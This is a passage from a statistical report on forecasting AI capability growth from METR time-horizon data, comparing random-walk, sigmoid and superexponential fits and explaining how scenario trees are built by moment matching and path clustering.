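The last column sums to 3.54. Dividing by three gives a variance of 1.18, and its square root is a volatility of 1.09 doublings per square root of a year. For a forecast one year ahead, the formula gives a variance of 1.18 × (1 + 1/2.70) = 1.62, so the predictive standard deviation is 1.27 doublings.

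The central forecast for 24 November 2026 is 28 hours, and one standard deviation either way covers 12 to 69 hours. That range understates the uncertainty because three degrees of freedom are too few to estimate the volatility precisely. Student's *t* distribution, the usual correction, gives a 90 percent interval of about 4 to 226 hours.

Fitting a straight line to the same five logarithms gives almost the same drift, 2.42 doublings a year, and a central forecast of 27 hours. But its one-year standard deviation is only 0.49 doublings. The two-year standard deviations differ even more, at 0.61 doublings for the line and 2.03 for the random walk.

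The random walk and the line agree in their central forecasts but give different probabilities of reaching a milestone. With Student's *t* in both cases, the random walk gives a 36 percent chance that the horizon will be at or above 40 hours after one year, and the line gives 17 percent. The branch probabilities in a tree depend on the whole distribution, so the modeller has to choose between the two or average them, with little basis in the data for deciding.

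### Fifty-one days of evidence

The step between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 contributes 3.26 of the 3.54 in the last column of the table. That step spans 51 days, which is 5 percent of the period, but accounts for about 92 percent of the variance estimate.

Some of that step may be measurement error. METR gives an interval of 32 to 106 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 74 to 201 for o3. If these are 95 percent intervals, the standard errors are about 0.44 and 0.37 doublings. If the errors are also independent, the standard error of the step is 0.57 doublings, nearly as large as the surplus of 0.67 on which the estimate depends.

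The errors aren't fully independent, because both models attempted the same tasks, and a set of tasks that overstates one model's ability will often overstate the other's. METR's reruns, in which it tested both models on its old and new tasks using both its old evaluation software, Vivaria, and the replacement, Inspect, provide a more direct check.

| Tasks | Software | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (minutes) | o3 (minutes) | Step (doublings) |
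|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Vivaria | 56 | 94 | 0.75 |
| Old | Inspect | 59 | 78 | 0.40 |
| New | Vivaria | 56 | 116 | 1.05 |
| New | Inspect | 57 | 119 | 1.06 |

With the old tasks and the new software, the step is 0.40 doublings, close to the 0.34 expected from the drift. With the new tasks, it is more than twice as large. The choice of tasks alone could therefore determine whether progress over those two months in spring 2025 looks unusually fast or ordinary.

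The volatility estimate is fragile for the same reason. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's true horizon was 92 minutes, which is inside METR's interval, and the other four values stay the same, the volatility falls from 1.09 to 0.19 and the one-year standard deviation falls from 1.27 doublings to 0.22. The drift stays at 2.41 because it depends only on the first and last models.

A better method would model variation in both real progress and measurement error. The variance of each step would then be σ²Δ plus the measurement variances of the two models. The measurement terms dominate over 51 days, when real progress has little time to vary, but matter much less over two years. Four steps are too few to estimate all of this, so a modeller would need to use METR's intervals and reruns to fix the measurement terms in advance.

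The drift estimate is more robust but depends heavily on GPT-4. METR's older task suite put that model's time horizon at 5.4 minutes instead of 3.5, and using that value would lower the drift to 2.18 doublings a year. The time-horizon scale is also doubtful for short tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, and three of the 4.1 doublings between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet fall in that range. If equal steps on the scale matched equal increases in difficulty, early progress would look slower and recent progress relatively faster.

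Lowering the last value by 20 percent, the largest effect METR reported for its March correction, would reduce the estimated drift by 0.12 doublings a year.

### The choice of window

METR's own estimates use more models than the five-value example, but they depend heavily on the starting date. The last two columns of the table below project each pace forward from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes on 24 November 2025.

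| Data from | Days per doubling, old tasks | Days per doubling, new tasks | Horizon after one year at the new-task pace | 40 hours reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 195.8 | 196.5 | 19 hours | June 2027 |
| 2023 onwards | 165.3 | 130.8 | 37 hours | December 2026 |
| 2024 onwards | 108.9 | 88.6 | 93 hours | August 2026 |

The longest window mixes two task suites because METR never ran the pre-2023 models on the new tasks and used their horizons from the old suite instead. METR gives an interval of 107 to 161 days for the middle window and none for the shortest. Later data have changed the middle estimate very little. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) puts the doubling time since 2023 at about 129 days as of October 2026.

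Shortening the window excludes older years that may no longer be relevant, but it leaves few models, so chance fluctuations matter more. How strongly the data support a faster recent pace depends on the volatility, which the five-value example shows is poorly determined. If volatility is 1.09, a drift estimated over two years has a standard error of 0.77 doublings a year, so the difference of 1.3 doublings a year between the windows from 2023 and 2024 could be chance. If volatility is 0.19, the standard error is 0.13, and the difference would be almost impossible to attribute to chance.

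Information from outside the series can help. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, links the recent pace to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. The post predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a sizable share of companies' computing budgets. This is a reason to give the long window some weight even if the acceleration is real.

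*I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes how one forecaster weighed the long-run trend against recent growth. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Because recent growth might be faster, the forecaster raised the median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of 40. Claude Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours early in the year.

### Exponential growth and its rivals

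All these estimates assume that horizons grow exponentially, so that drift is constant on the logarithmic scale. A close fit is weak evidence for this assumption, because almost any steadily rising series has a high *R*² against time. METR's original regression had an *R*² of 0.98, meaning that the line accounted for 98 percent of the variation in the logarithms. The five values above give 0.99, though they are little help in predicting later values.

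Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, proposed a rival in February 2026. They fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, to METR's horizons for 15 frontier models up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max:

horizon = γ × σ(δ₁ × date + δ₂)

Here σ is the same S-shaped function as in the ECI equation, not the volatility. The ceiling is γ, the growth rate is δ₁, and δ₂ sets the timing. Growth is fastest at the inflection point, halfway up the curve, and slows after that. METR had reported that a sigmoid fit put this point far in the future. Ge and colleagues placed it at 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

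Data from the early part of a sigmoid cannot determine its ceiling, γ. Well below the inflection point, the curve is almost exactly the exponential γe^δ₂ × e^(δ₁ × date). The ceiling and the timing parameter δ₂ affect the fit only through the product γe^δ₂, so a low ceiling reached soon and a high one reached much later match the data equally well.

Ge and colleagues got a definite answer partly because they minimised errors in raw minutes. On that scale, the typical error is about 5 minutes for their sigmoid and 18 for METR's exponential. But 5 minutes is longer than GPT-4's horizon on METR's new tasks, so the early models hardly influence the fit. METR fitted its curve by minimising errors in logarithms, so comparing errors in minutes puts it at a disadvantage. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair. They consider continued exponential growth plausible and say they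 aim to show how fragile the forecasts are.

The sigmoid can still be tested against later models. A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, which here is June 2025. The record models on either side of that date, o3 and Grok 4, had horizons of 94 and 109 minutes on the old tasks, so the predicted ceiling is about 200 minutes.

Claude Opus 4.5, released five days after the last model in the fit, was already above the implied ceiling. METR measured it at 289 minutes on the old tasks, but its interval extended down to 110 minutes, so this result alone was not decisive. The result for Claude Opus 4.6 was decisive, because its 719 minutes are more than three times the ceiling and even the lower end of its interval, five hours, is above it.

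That horizon comes from the new task suite, and METR lists several reasons why it may be too high. Leaving out publicly available tasks reduces it to 7 hours 11 minutes. Errors in the human completion times could justify cutting frontier horizons by up to 60 percent, though METR's best guess is about 30 percent. A 60 percent cut would leave 288 minutes, still well above 200. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* also concludes that the next model broke the forecast.

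Ge and colleagues also propose a second model, which is harder to test. It multiplies two sigmoids, one for the underlying language model and one for reasoning, the ability to work through a problem in steps before answering. They show that a product of staggered sigmoids can look exponential until the last component levels off. In their fit, the inflection point for the underlying model was in November 2024, and the one for reasoning was due in June 2026. The combined curve stays close to METR's line until about July 2026 and then flattens.

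Testing that prediction requires models released after July 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) describes a November report for METR by Kinniment and colleagues. Citing The Information, Faisal writes that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Horizons were still doubling roughly every 3.6 months. This is evidence against a plateau in mid-2026, although the figures are second-hand and METR had changed its tasks again.

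The same result offers a rough check on the worked example. Both the random walk and the straight line predict about 19 hours for GPT-6 Astra's release in early September 2026. If a working week is 40 hours, the outcome is about one standard deviation above the random walk's forecast and more than two above the line's. This suggests that the line's error band is too narrow, though one result can't settle it.

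None of this shows that the trend will last. Astral Codex Ten argues that someone who knows nothing about the causes of a trend should expect it to continue for about as long as it already has. AI's rapid growth had lasted seven years, counting from 2019. Under this rule, the chance of at least *s* more years is 7/(7 + *s*), which leaves a 22 percent chance that the trend ends within two years. The rule is only a default for complete ignorance, and anyone with evidence about computing budgets or training methods should use that evidence instead.

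The benchmark trend may also not hold for ordinary work. Naam reports that from June to October 2026, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete with 80 percent success grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

### Growth faster than exponential

Other forecasters think the curve may bend upwards. In *Timelines Forecast*, part of the AI 2027 project, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) considered a superexponential path on which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. Lifland gave this path a probability of 45 percent, the same as exponential growth, and Jurkovic gave it 40 percent. Both gave 10 percent to growth that slows down.

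Their conceptual argument is that long tasks may differ less from one another than short ones do. A person who can manage a one-month project may need few extra skills for a two-month project, but moving from a one-day project to a two-day project may require more. They concede that this may not hold for AI, which so far has relied more on knowledge than on general reasoning.

If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, their median estimate, ten doublings take 45 months at a constant pace but only 29 months if each takes 10% less time than the last. Because 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … adds up to 10, infinitely many doublings would fit into 45 months, so the formula can only describe a limited stretch of the future.

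An early test suggested that AI 2027's superexponential curve was too steep, though a gentler acceleration could still fit the data. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, noted that GPT-5's horizon at 80 percent reliability was 25 minutes. A commenter pointed out that AI 2027's curve reached 4 hours by the end of 2025. According to METR, Claude Opus 4.6's 80 percent horizon was somewhat over an hour in early 2026, and other reasonable ways of fitting the success curve would at most double it.

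In April 2026, Epoch AI made a broader comparison of eight curves, including straight lines, lines with a break and several kinds of accelerating growth. It fitted them to four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and the coding benchmark WeirdML V2. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the earliest data, scored its predictions for the following six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. This is a fairer test than comparing how well the curves fit past data, because a flexible curve can match past noise without predicting any better.

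Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, did best on three of the four measures. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. On the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, a single straight line did best. Epoch AI warns that several accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so it can't give a precise growth rate. None of the eight curves it compared had a ceiling, so the comparison did not test the sigmoid.

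More recent evidence of acceleration comes from METR's study of Anthropic, which found nearly twice the earlier pace since October 2025. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development), the blogger thezvi notes that anyone using only public models could still argue that there was a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. Anthropic's unreleased models make that argument harder to defend. In a forecast, a single jump raises every later value by the same number of doublings, while a doubled growth rate adds more doublings every year.

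## Matching moments to choose branches and probabilities

A drift and a volatility describe a continuous spread of outcomes, but a scenario tree has only a few branches at each node. Moment matching chooses those branches and their probabilities so that they share summary statistics with the full distribution. These are usually the first four moments: the mean, the variance, the skewness (how lopsided the distribution is) and the kurtosis (how much of the variance comes from extreme outcomes). A normal distribution has a skewness of 0 and a kurtosis of 3.

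### The optimisation problem

Høyland and Wallace (2001), in *Generating scenario trees for multi-stage decision problems*, introduced the method. The modeller decides on the number of branches, *K*, and lists the statistics that the branches should reproduce. The branch values *x*₁, …, *x_K* and their probabilities *p*₁, …, *p_K* are all unknown. A computer searches for the values and probabilities that minimise

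Σ*_m* *w_m* × (*f_m*(*x*, *p*) − *T_m*)²

subject to *p*₁ + … + *p_K* = 1, with no probability below zero. *T_m* is the target for statistic *m*, *f_m* is the same statistic calculated from the branches, and *w_m* is the weight on that target. If the branches can hit every target, the minimum is zero and the weights make no difference. Users can specify any statistics they like, even inconsistent ones, in which case the search returns a compromise that depends on the weights.

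For a single variable with normal targets, the branches can be worked out by hand. One branch sits at the mean, and two outer branches sit *a* standard deviations on either side, each with probability *p*. Symmetry ensures that the mean and skewness match. Matching the variance requires 2*pa*² = 1, and matching the kurtosis requires 2*pa*⁴ = 3. Dividing the second equation by the first gives *a*² = 3, so the outer branches lie √3 standard deviations from the mean with probability 1/6 each, and the middle branch has probability 2/3. The fifth moment also matches, because it is zero for any symmetric distribution. The first mismatch is in the sixth moment, which is 9 for the three branches and 15 for the normal distribution.

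In larger problems, the error can have several local minima, and the search may stop at a poor one. In *Stable optimisation-based scenario generation via game theoretic approach*, Bounitsis, Papageorgiou and Charitopoulos (2023) describe two common failures that leave the tree with fewer distinct outcomes than the modeller intended. The search may give several branches the same value, or give some branches a probability of zero. Adding the cumulative distribution to the targets can help, but the results remain sensitive to the weights on the error terms. They therefore treat the error terms as players in a bargaining game. In their test on a capacity-planning problem, this made the solutions more stable when the weights changed.

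### How many branches the targets need

With one variable, *K* branches have *K* values and *K* − 1 free probabilities, since the probabilities sum to one. The number of unknowns, 2*K* − 1, should be at least the number of target moments, so matching four moments takes at least three branches. Two branches have only three unknowns, and their kurtosis always equals one plus the square of their skewness, so a symmetric pair has a kurtosis of 1 however far apart its values are.

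A tree with *K* branches for *I* variables has (*I* + 1)*K* − 1 unknowns. Matching four moments each for the time horizon and the ECI, plus their correlation, gives nine targets, and a tree with four branches has 11 unknowns.

A tree can have more unknowns than targets and still have no solution. Twelve variables have 48 moments and 66 correlations, or 114 targets, and nine branches supply 116 unknowns. But nine points span at most eight dimensions, so some of the twelve variables would be exact combinations of the others. Unless the target correlations allow this, the tree needs at least 13 branches.

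### Fixed values and many variables

The problem becomes much easier if the modeller chooses the branch values first and leaves only the probabilities unknown. Each moment, measured around the target mean, is then a weighted sum of the probabilities. Replacing squared errors with absolute ones turns the problem into a linear program:

minimise Σ*_m* *w_m* × (*u_m* + *v_m*), where Σ*_k* *p_k* × (*x_k* − mean)*^m* − *T_m* = *u_m* − *v_m*

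Here *T_m* is the target for the *m*th moment around the mean, and *u_m* and *v_m* are the amounts by which the tree overshoots or undershoots it. Neither can be negative, and the probabilities again sum to one. Standard software quickly finds the global minimum. Bounitsis and colleagues credit Ji and colleagues (2005) with the first such version.

The branch values can come from simulation. In *A Learning- and Scenario-based MPC Design for Nonlinear Systems in LPV Framework*, Bao, Abbas and Mohammadpour Velni (2023) use this approach in a controller for engineering systems. They group similar simulated outcomes with the k-means algorithm and take the branch values from the resulting clusters. They then use an optimiser to choose the probabilities to match the first four moments.

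Fixing the values leaves *K* − 1 unknowns, so matching four moments generally takes five branches. Badly placed values can also make a target impossible to match. For example, if no branch lies more than 1.5 standard deviations from the mean, the kurtosis cannot exceed 1.5², or 2.25. Five branches at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 standard deviations match the normal targets, with probabilities of 1/12, 1/6, 1/2, 1/6 and 1/12.

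*A heuristic for moment-matching scenario generation* (Høyland, Kaut and Wallace, 2003) presents a faster method for problems with many variables. The method simulates each variable separately and transforms the values with a cubic function until their first four moments match the targets. It then mixes the variables using the Cholesky decomposition (a kind of square root of the correlation matrix) to give them the right correlations. Mixing disturbs the higher moments, so the method repeats both corrections until the errors are small. It generated 1,000 one-period scenarios for 12 variables in 16 seconds.

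For AI, the obstacle is limited data rather than speed. A tree covering 12 capability measures would need 66 correlations, all estimated from the same small group of models.

### A two-stage tree for the time horizon

The following tree is an invented illustration. It uses the drift of 2.41 doublings a year and the volatility of 1.09 from the five-model example, treats both estimates as exact, and assumes that the yearly shocks are normally distributed. It starts from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes on 24 November 2025. The outer branches lie √3 × 1.09 = 1.89 doublings from the mean, so each year the horizon grows by 0.52, 2.41 or 4.30 doublings.

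| First year | Probability | Horizon after one year | Possible horizons after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1/6 | 7.7 hours | 11, 41 or 151 hours |
| Middle | 2/3 | 28 hours | 41, 151 or 558 hours |
| Fast | 1/6 | 105 hours | 151, 558 or 2,064 hours |

Each first-year branch splits into three in the second year, also with probabilities of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6, so the tree has nine paths. On the logarithmic scale, the tree matches the first five moments of the continuous model after one year and after two.

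The tree's probabilities for a 40-hour milestone are much less accurate. After one year, only the fast branch is above 40 hours, so the tree gives a 17 percent chance, while the continuous model gives 32 percent. That 32 percent is slightly below the random walk's earlier 36 percent, which allowed for uncertainty in the drift and volatility. After two years, only two slow years in a row leave the horizon below 40 hours, so the tree gives 1 − 1/36, or 97 percent, compared with 89 percent in the continuous model.

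The two-year result also depends on where the second-lowest outcome happens to fall. That outcome is 40.7 hours, barely above the milestone, and has a probability of 22 percent. If the milestone were 42 hours, the tree's probability of reaching it would drop from 97 to 75 percent, while the continuous model's would change by about one point.

The same tree estimates some other quantities very well. The average horizon after one year is 37.7 hours in both the tree and the continuous model, even though the tree was built to match moments of the horizon's logarithm. Averages of smooth functions depend mostly on the lower moments, which the tree reproduces. A milestone is a step function that switches from no to yes at exactly 40 hours, so this reasoning does not apply to it.

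A fixed drift also makes the second year independent of the first, but an uncertain drift should be re-estimated after each year. Adding the fast first year to the original 2.70 years of data would raise the estimate to 2.92 doublings a year, and adding the slow one would lower it to 1.90. Moment matching allows this because each node can have its own targets. Høyland and Wallace suggest adjusting the mean and variance at later nodes by rules set in advance, according to *Financial scenario generation for stochastic multi-stage decision processes as facility location problems* (Hochreiter and Pflug, 2006).

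The adjustment has a large effect after a slow year. With the drift still at 2.41, the tree gives an 83 percent chance of going from 7.7 hours to at least 40 in the second year. Lowering the drift to 1.90 with the same volatility reduces that chance to 17 percent. In the continuous model it falls less, from 51 to 33 percent, so much of the tree's drop comes from having only three branches.

### Equal moments, different probabilities

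The one-year error is not a peculiarity of one tree. Another three-branch tree has the same mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis:

- 9.9 hours, with probability 30 percent
- 40 hours, with probability 66 percent
- 193 hours, with probability 4 percent

If the middle branch counts as reaching the milestone, the chance of reaching it is 70 percent. If that branch falls a minute short, the chance is 4 percent, and the moments barely change. A classical inequality due to Chebyshev and Markov shows that these are the extremes, and any probability between them is compatible with the four moments.

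Hochreiter and Pflug made a similar objection using four distributions with the same first four moments. For each one, they solved the newsvendor problem, in which a seller chooses how much to stock before knowing demand. Each unit of unmet demand costs 1 and each unsold unit costs 1.3. The table gives their solutions, with demand and stock shown as differences from average demand. The last two columns are calculated from the same distributions.

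| Distribution of demand | Best stock level | Chance of demand above 1.3 | Chance of demand above 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | −0.32 | 23% | 19% |
| Mixture of two normal distributions | −0.50 | 23% | 18% |
| Five equally likely values | 0 | 20% | 20% |
| Five values with rare extremes | −1.40 | 44% | 1% |

The best stock level is the 43rd percentile of demand, because 1/(1 + 1.3) is about 0.43. Moments do not determine percentiles, so a seller who knows only the moments can stock far too much or too little. Hochreiter and Pflug conclude that moment matching is an unreliable way to approximate a distribution, though they acknowledge evidence that it can do better than crude random sampling. They prefer to minimise a measure of distance between the whole distribution and the tree.

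Defenders of moment matching can answer that a tree does not need to resemble the distribution in every respect. Høyland and Wallace argue that the statistics worth matching depend on the problem. Kaut and Wallace (2007), in *Evaluation of scenario-generation methods for stochastic programming*, judge a method by how well it suits a given decision model. For example, if a planner's costs depend on the square of the forecast error, the mean and variance are enough to choose the best forecast, and the tree can get the rest of the distribution wrong without affecting that choice.

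This answer is sound, but it doesn't justify using the standard four moments for milestone problems. Suppose a regulator must decide now whether to spend 8 units to prevent 30 units of harm, which will occur if the horizon reaches 40 hours within a year. The expected harm is 5 units in the three-branch tree and 9.7 in the continuous model, so the regulator would act only under the continuous model. The decision depends on the probability of reaching 40 hours within the year, which was not one of the statistics the tree was built to match.

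### Trees that preserve the crossing probability

A tree with *K* optimally placed branches can match the first 2*K* − 1 moments of the normal distribution, but its crossing probability becomes more accurate slowly and erratically as branches are added.

| One-year tree | Branches | Chance of at least 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Matches 5 moments | 3 | 17% |
| Matches 7 moments | 4 | 50% |
| Matches 9 moments | 5 | 23% |
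| Matches 13 moments | 7 | 27% |
| Boundary at 40 hours, mean and variance matched | 4 | 32% |
| Crossing probability and four moments matched | 6 | 32% |
| Continuous model | – | 32% |

The fourth branch makes the estimate worse because an even number of branches leaves none in the middle. Half of the probability then lies above the median, and here that entire half is also above 40 hours.

Splitting the continuous distribution at the 40-hour milestone works better. This puts 68 percent of the probability below the boundary and 32 percent above it. The modeller then represents each part with two branches, one standard deviation either side of that part's mean. The lower branches have horizons of 11 and 32 hours, with a probability of 34 percent each, and the upper branches have horizons of 44 and 97 hours, with 16 percent each. The tree reproduces the crossing probability, the mean and the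 variance exactly, but its kurtosis is only 1.9, so it understates the chance of extreme outcomes.

Alternatively, the crossing probability can be a target in the linear version. It is the sum of the probabilities on the branches at or above 40 hours, so it adds one linear equation. Five fixed branches have just enough free probabilities to match four moments, so the extra target requires a sixth branch.

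| Horizon after one year | 6.3 hours | 13 hours | 28 hours | 41 hours | 60 hours | 128 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 8.0% | 18.7% | 40.8% | 13.0% | 10.6% | 8.8% |

The last three probabilities add up to 32 percent, and the tree still matches all four moments. A second milestone would need another target and usually another branch.

The modeller can often do without branches at the last stage. If nobody makes a decision after the second year, the modeller can stop the tree after one year and give each node a crossing probability from the continuous model. Those probabilities are 51 percent after a slow year, 96 percent after a middle year and almost 100 percent after a fast one. Weighting them by 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6 gives 89 percent, the same as the full continuous model. The original three branches are accurate here because the chance of crossing in the second year varies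 smoothly with the horizon at the end of the first.

All these remedies make the tree agree with the continuous model, which may be wrong. The straight line fitted to the same five models gave 17 percent, so a modeller who sets 32 percent as a target has already chosen the random walk over the straight line.

### What four increments can reveal

So far the skewness and kurtosis have come from an assumed normal distribution. The record in the five-model example is too short to estimate them from, because it has only four increments, and four increments cannot have a kurtosis as high as a normal distribution's.

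To see why, subtract the mean from the increments and divide by their standard deviation (calculated with a divisor of four). The results, *z*₁ to *z*₄, sum to zero and their squares sum to 4. The sample kurtosis is the average of their fourth powers. For any four numbers that sum to zero,

Σ*z*⁴ = ½(Σ*z*²)² − 4*z*₁*z*₂*z*₃*z*₄

so the sample kurtosis is 2 − *z*₁*z*₂*z*₃*z*₄. It can exceed 2 only if the product is negative, which means that one value has the opposite sign to the other three.

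Let *s* be the size of that one value. The sizes of the other three add up to *s*, and their product is largest when they are equal, at (*s*/3)³, so the product of all four has size at most *s*⁴/27. The squares of the other three add up to at least *s*²/3, so *s*² + *s*²/3 is at most 4, and *s*² is at most 3. The product's size is therefore at most 9/27, or 1/3, and the kurtosis is at most 2 + 1/3 = 7/3.

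Kurtosis is never less than one plus the square of skewness. Since kurtosis here is at most 7/3, the square of skewness is at most 7/3 − 1 = 4/3, and skewness lies between −1.155 and 1.155. Samples reach both limits when three increments are equal and the fourth is different.

The example comes close to both. The four steps have a skewness of about 1.0 and a kurtosis of about 2.2 once the expected growth is subtracted from each increment and the result is divided by the square root of the time gap. Both figures mostly reflect the 51-day step from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to o3.

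Statistical software often applies a bias correction that can raise the kurtosis estimate above 7/3. For these four steps, the correction raises it from 2.2 to 5.9. Each outer branch of a symmetric three-branch tree has a probability of 1/(2 × kurtosis), so the correction would lower the chance of reaching 40 hours after one year from 23 percent to 9 percent.

Even a somewhat longer record would be too short to estimate kurtosis precisely. METR's 11 record-setting models provide ten increments, but reducing the standard error of the kurtosis to 0.5 takes about 100 independent increments for normal data, and more if extreme outcomes are common.

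### Substitutes for missing moments

One substitute is a prior, an assumption made before looking at the data. The normal distribution is the simplest choice, but it rules out frequent large jumps. A modeller who expects occasional breakthroughs could choose a higher kurtosis, though the record can't show whether 4 or 10 is more realistic.

A more cautious prior can make it impossible to match moments beyond the mean and variance. The Student's *t* distribution behind the random-walk forecast, with three degrees of freedom, has such heavy tails that its skewness and kurtosis do not exist. Every distribution has percentiles, and Mitra (2009), in *Optimisation of Stochastic Programming by Hidden Markov Modelling based Scenario Generation*, notes that a tree can match these instead, without a formula for the full distribution.

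A modeller can calculate moments from the pooled increments of many series, such as those in Farmer and Lafond's study of 53 technologies, but then has to assume that AI progress has the same pattern of shocks as the pooled series. Pooling AI benchmarks instead avoids comparisons with other industries, but the shocks to different benchmarks are not independent.

If an analyst standardises each series with the mean and standard deviation of its own four increments, no series can have a kurtosis above 7/3, and neither can the average over a thousand series. Estimating volatility from earlier data and applying it to later errors, as Farmer and Lafond did, avoids this limit, but mistakes in the volatility estimate then make extreme values more common.

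Experts can supply targets. According to Hochreiter and Pflug, Høyland and Wallace get seven percentiles of the future outcome from an expert, fit a continuous distribution to them and calculate the four moments from it. They take correlations from historical data. Expert judgment can add knowledge that the series lacks, such as plans for new training methods. But the extreme percentiles, which affect the kurtosis most, are the hardest to check against experience.

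The forecaster who expected a 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026 gave a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. These figures are nearly symmetric on a logarithmic scale, and a normal distribution fitted to them has a standard deviation of 0.84 doublings. They do not show the shape of the outer tails, so any kurtosis calculated from them would come from the fitted curve. But the 80th percentile gives a crossing probability, a 20 percent chance of at least 40 hours, which a tree can use as a target without converting it into moments.

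## Building trees from simulated paths and checking the approximation

Moment matching reduces a model of capability growth to a few statistics, which may not preserve the chance of crossing a milestone. The main alternative is to fit a model, simulate thousands of whole paths from it, and merge similar paths until they form a tree.

### From a fitted model to a fan

In other fields, the input is often a set of separate recorded histories. *New Algorithms And Fast Implementations To Approximate Stochastic Processes* (Kirui, Pflug and Pichler, 2020) uses 52 weeks of hourly electricity load, with each week as one path. Pachón-García and colleagues illustrate their software package, scentree, with 400 days of demand, each divided into three periods. The package forecasts the next day, then creates 80 alternative days by adding the forecast errors from 80 past days to that forecast. This method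 doesn't assume normally distributed errors, and it preserves correlations between the periods of a day.

AI capability has only one history. Scentree never uses the same past error twice in a fan, so it cannot make more paths than it has errors. The four steps in the five-model example would give at most four paths. Kirui and colleagues also offer a method for small samples, which builds new paths by picking among recorded ones and adding noise, but here there is only one recorded path to pick from.

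The paths for a capability tree therefore have to come from an assumed model, such as the random walk with drift. Simulation makes it easy to include uncertainty about the drift. In the illustration below, each path has its own drift, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 2.41 doublings a year and a standard deviation of 0.66, the standard error from the five-model example. A random shock is added each year, with the volatility fixed at 1.09. Every path starts from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes.

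### Merging paths by stage

Kirui and colleagues describe a method called nested clustering, which turns a fan into a tree one stage at a time:

1. Divide all the paths into groups according to their values at the first stage. The usual algorithm, k-means, starts with a guess at the centre of each group, assigns every path to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its paths, and repeats until the groups settle.
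2. Turn each group into a node. Its value is the group's average, and its probability is the group's share of the paths.
3. Within each group, cluster the paths again by their values at the next stage. The resulting groups become that node's children.
4. Continue to the last stage.

The nodes below come from the invented example, with a very large number of simulated paths and three groups in the first year. Averages are taken on the logarithmic scale.

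| First year | Share of paths | Horizon at the node | Paths at or above 40 hours after one year | Average growth in the second year | Paths at or above 160 hours after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 27% | 9.6 hours | 0% | 2.0 doublings | 7% |
| Middle | 46% | 28 hours | 17% | 2.4 doublings | 47% |
| Fast | 27% | 83 hours | 100% | 2.8 doublings | 91% |
| All paths | 100% | – | 35% | 2.4 doublings | 48% |

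Paths that grow quickly in the first year also tend to grow quickly in the second, because many of them drew a high drift. Clustering the paths therefore re-estimates the drift at each node automatically, without the separate rule that the moment-matching tree needed.

The node values alone still give the wrong chance of reaching a milestone. After one year, only the fast node is above 40 hours, which suggests a 27 percent chance, but 35 percent of the paths are at or above 40 hours. The modeller can avoid this error by storing the share of paths at or above the milestone at each node, as the table does. Replacing each group with its average also removes 19 percent of the first-year variance.

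Building a tree takes many more simulated paths than the tree has nodes. Three branches a year for four years give 81 endpoints, so 10,000 paths leave an average of about 123 at each, and fewer at the extremes. *S3TS* (Pavirani, Claessens and colleagues, 2026), a study of electricity balancing, limits the number of endpoints by splitting each node into three only at two early stages. It also groups paths by their whole history up to each stage, not just the latest value.

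Scentree instead uses the forward tree construction of Heitsch and Römisch. This method also starts with all paths at the root and works forward, but each node takes its value from one of the simulated paths, not from an average. Suppose five equally likely paths grow by 1.0, 2.0, 2.4, 2.9 and 4.5 doublings in the first year, and the tree may have two branches.

The algorithm first selects the path at 2.4 as a representative because it has the smallest total distance to the others. It then adds the path at 4.5, which most reduces the remaining distance. Each other path joins the nearer representative, so the branch at 2.4 contains four paths and has a probability of 80 percent, and the branch at 4.5 has the remaining 20 percent. The algorithm repeats the selection within each group for the second year.

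For the same five paths, k-means would form the same groups but represent the larger one by its average, 2.08. That preserves the overall average growth of 2.56 doublings, while forward construction raises it to 2.82. But every value in the forward-constructed tree is one the model produced.

In the demand example, scentree reduces 80 paths to a tree with four nodes after the first period, seven after the second and nine after the third. At least five of the seven second-period nodes have only one child, so the tree has no uncertainty about the last period from those nodes.

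### Measuring when information arrives

To judge a tree, a modeller needs to measure how far it is from the original model. Comparing only the final values is not enough, because two trees can have the same final values but differ in when the outcome becomes known. Suppose the best time horizon is 20 hours now, will still be 20 hours in a year, and after two years will be either 20 or 80 hours with equal probability. In one tree, nobody learns which it will be until the second year. In the other, developers disclose after one year whether their next training run has worked, which settles the outcome.

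The two trees contain the same paths with the same probabilities, but they lead to different decisions. The regulator from the earlier example can pay 10 units now or 14 in a year to prevent 30 units of harm at 40 hours. It would wait if developers disclose early and act now if they don't.

The nested distance, which Georg Pflug and Alois Pichler developed, detects this difference. It extends the transportation distance, the lowest cost of turning one set of probabilities into another by moving probability between paths:

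distance = minimum over π of Σ π(*i*, *j*) × *d*(*i*, *j*)

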